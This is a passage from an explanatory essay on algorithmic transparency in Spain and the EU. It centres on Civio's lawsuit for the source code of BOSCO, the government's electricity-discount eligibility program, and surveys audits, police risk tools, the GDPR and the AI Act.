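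Spain requires somewhat more disclosure at work. *Nadie da duros a cuatro pesetas* (Beltran de Heredia Ruiz, 2022) analyses a duty that came with the 2021 law on delivery riders. Companies must tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. Informing representatives makes sense because they can compare many workers' cases, which a single rider can't do.

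A second demand is to explain individual decisions. "Your household income is 300 euros over the limit" is a useful explanation because the applicant can check both the income and the limit. A program that learned from examples contains no such explanation. Engineers can change one input at a time until the decision changes, then report that a slightly higher income would have changed it. That may be true, but a different postcode might have changed it too, and the company chooses which to mention.

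An explanation can also hide how arbitrary a result is. Telos, a magazine from the Telefónica foundation, describes how two models built from the same data can give opposite estimates of one person's risk of illness, one high and the other low. The patient could receive an accurate explanation of either result without learning that it depended on which model the hospital had bought.

Publishing the code, the third demand, is most useful when people wrote the rules, because a lawyer and a programmer can then compare the code with the regulation. In a machine-learning system, the code people wrote mainly describes how to learn, and the rule the system learned is hard to read from its internal numbers. Publishing those numbers as well would let outsiders run the system on their own cases, but they would still need realistic cases, and the training data may be medical or criminal records that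 nobody should publish.

The fourth demand, an algorithmic audit, is the only one that tests for bias directly, because auditors compare results across many people. They don't necessarily need the code. ProPublica had only COMPAS's scores and public records, and *Gender Shades* tested systems by submitting photographs. But auditors can miss a group they didn't think to check, and their results go out of date when the company retrains the system. They may also be unable to find out what would have happened to the people the system turned down.

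Sánchez-Monedero (2019), in *¿Cómo auditar (parcialmente) los sistemas sociotécnicos?*, proposed a broader audit that combines software analysis, interviews with officials and practitioners, and focus groups with the people affected. This can catch problems that aren't in the software, such as staff who never overrule it.

An audit of a system that learns would usually reveal more about discrimination than its code would. Spain's main legal fight over openness, however, was about the code of a program that doesn't learn.

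### How BOSCO decides

BOSCO is the Spanish government's program for checking who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Salas has no known article about it. The program applies rules that officials wrote in advance, so it is ordinary automation rather than artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Fuertes considers it necessary to distinguish the two before regulating either.

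The 2017 rules set an income limit that depends on household size and can be higher in special circumstances, such as disability or gender violence. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that decided the case, puts the discount at 35%, or 50% for the poorest households.

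A customer applies to an electricity company, which has five working days to enter the household's details in BOSCO, a program connected to tax and social security records. The company then sees one of three messages: the customer meets the requirements, the customer does not meet them, or BOSCO could not carry out the check.

For the third message, the ministerial order that the Supreme Court quotes requires the company to reject the application and pass on the reason. A lower court described the message as a request for more documents, not a refusal. A family that gives up after the rejection pays the full price, even if it qualified.

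Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public authorities, had built its own web application to tell people whether they qualified for the discount. According to Valdivia (2022), in an article that discloses a link to Civio's legal team, thousands used it, and some reported that the government had turned them down even though Civio's calculation showed they qualified. In court, Civio pointed to two errors. BOSCO refused the discount to widows, and it asked large families for consent that the rules didn't require. It is unclear how many households lost money this way.

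Civio found the errors without the source code by comparing results with the published rules, which is an argument for audits. Access to the code would still be useful, because complaints reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a reader of the code could look for the rest. But the code wouldn't reveal every problem, since even a correct program gives a wrong answer if the tax record it uses is out of date.

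### Seven years in court

In September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for the code, the technical specification and the test results. The ministry didn't answer, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, the public body that hears such complaints, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council considered intellectual property.

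The ministry handed over two documents, one describing what BOSCO does and the other listing test cases. Civio went to court for the code and lost in December 2021, then lost its appeal at the National Court in April 2024.

The government's lawyers argued that BOSCO is only a tool and that the conditions for the discount are in the law, not in the program. Anyone who disagrees with a refusal can therefore show that she meets the conditions, and a judge can check this without reading any code. They are right about the person who appeals, but her appeal does little for everyone else with the same problem, because a win for one widow doesn't oblige anyone to look for the faulty rule that affected the others. The households that most need the discount are also unlikely to have the time or money for a lawsuit.

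Civio replied that no official takes part in the decision, so in practice the program's version of the rules is the one that applies. As a fallback, it asked for only the part of the code that decides who qualifies.

The Transparency Council withdrew from the case before the Supreme Court heard it, leaving the government to defend the refusal alone. On 11 September 2025 the court ruled for Civio and ordered access to the source code. It held that automated public decisions create a duty of "algorithmic transparency", especially when they concern the social rights of people in need. Depending on the case, the duty can mean explaining a program's basic features or releasing its code.

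In *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, Wisner Glusko calls the judgment a turning point. The anti-fraud office of the Ayuntamiento de Madrid, in its *Informe 6/2025* (2025), described it as especially relevant to requests for source code. But the transparency law still requires authorities to weigh the interests in each case, so the ruling doesn't automatically open the code of every public program. It is unclear whether the ministry has since given Civio the code.

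### The case for keeping code secret

Companies object that publishing code gives away trade secrets. A firm that has spent years developing a hiring tool could quickly lose its advantage, and fewer firms might then bother to build good ones. But secrecy harms people like Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after taking a COMPAS score into account. Lousada Arochena (2024) recounts in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos discriminatorios* that the state's Supreme Court found no violation of his right to due process. A reasonable compromise is to show the program in confidence to a court or an independent auditor, since neither competes with the company.

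The objection is much weaker for software that belongs to the state. The ministry feared that someone might copy BOSCO, but it has no competitors in awarding Spanish electricity discounts. Copyright also doesn't require secrecy, since published novels are copyrighted. Civio warned that the government's reading would let authorities withhold most of what they write, because copyright protects nearly all of it. According to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the court held that the state cannot use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny.

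The government's best argument was security. A ministry expert told the first court that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" flaws, which the program's makers don't yet know about. They might use BOSCO to reach tax records, or learn which applicants were disabled or victims of gender violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre also concluded that disclosure makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The National Court found that Civio had not rebutted this evidence.

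Publishing code can help attackers, but keeping it secret doesn't remove the flaws, and it stops friendly experts from finding them. Much of the software that runs the internet is public, and its safety depends on protecting passwords and keys and on fixing mistakes quickly. An old program that nobody has checked is a harder case, so the government should review the code before releasing it and hold back the parts that connect to other databases. It could still publish the rule that decides whether a widow qualifies, which shouldn't need to contain anything useful to an attacker.

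Openness can also help people cheat. Google (2017) wrote that people have always tried to trick their way up its search rankings. If it published its full ranking method, the sites that followed it best would soon fill the first page of results. The same applies to software that looks for fraud, because a liar who knows which details arouse suspicion will leave them out.

Applicants have little opportunity to game BOSCO, because the income limits are already public and a family can't fake a low income just by knowing the limit. Secrecy is easier to defend when a system relies on clues that people can change without changing what the system is meant to measure. Even then, an authority can publish the error rates while keeping the clues secret.

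Finally, although most people can't read code, they can still benefit when specialists do, as they do with a bank's accounts. The difficulty of reading it is a more serious objection for machine learning, where even specialists may not understand a model's numbers. That is a good reason to test such a system, but not to keep it secret.

### Police and prison scores

These objections are stronger for police and prison software, where mistakes can also do the most harm. Salas is not known to have reported on any such system in Spain.

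Lousada Arochena discusses RisCanvi, the Catalan prison score, and two police systems, VioGén and VeriPol. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported gender violence will be attacked again, and VeriPol was meant to detect false robbery reports. He writes that the main problem with all three is a lack of transparency, which makes it hard to check whether they respect people's rights. He adds that critics also doubt how well the systems predict. The police stopped using VeriPol in 2024.

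Outsiders have still managed partial audits. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation examined VioGén without access to the system, using public statistics and interviews with women who had been through it. The foundation reported that officers kept the program's score in 95% of cases, although they could raise it. Eticas could not have learned that from the code, but it would have needed more than interviews to find out how the program weighed each answer in the police questionnaire.

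A court case can lead a government to stop using a system without settling whether the system is biased. SyRI, a Dutch system, combined large amounts of government data to predict social security fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague accepted that such tools can be lawful, but found that SyRI didn't protect privacy well enough. As Lousada Arochena notes, the judges didn't rule on the claim that it discriminated, but the government still stopped using it.

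### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations can make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. They must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rules in two judgments. In December 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so a company can't avoid the rules just by leaving the final decision to someone else.

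The second case, in February 2025, began with an Austrian customer who couldn't get a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data the company had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The ruling gives individuals a right to this explanation, but not to the code. If a company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

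The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, public benefits and policing. Developers will have to check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use these systems to make decisions about people will have to tell those people, and anyone seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation.

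Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems they already use. For most of these uses, developers will assess their own compliance, so the Act doesn't guarantee an independent audit. The public also won't be able to see entries for police systems in the EU's register.

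BOSCO probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people. A widow it wrongly rejects would have to rely on the GDPR, Spanish administrative law and the Supreme Court's ruling.
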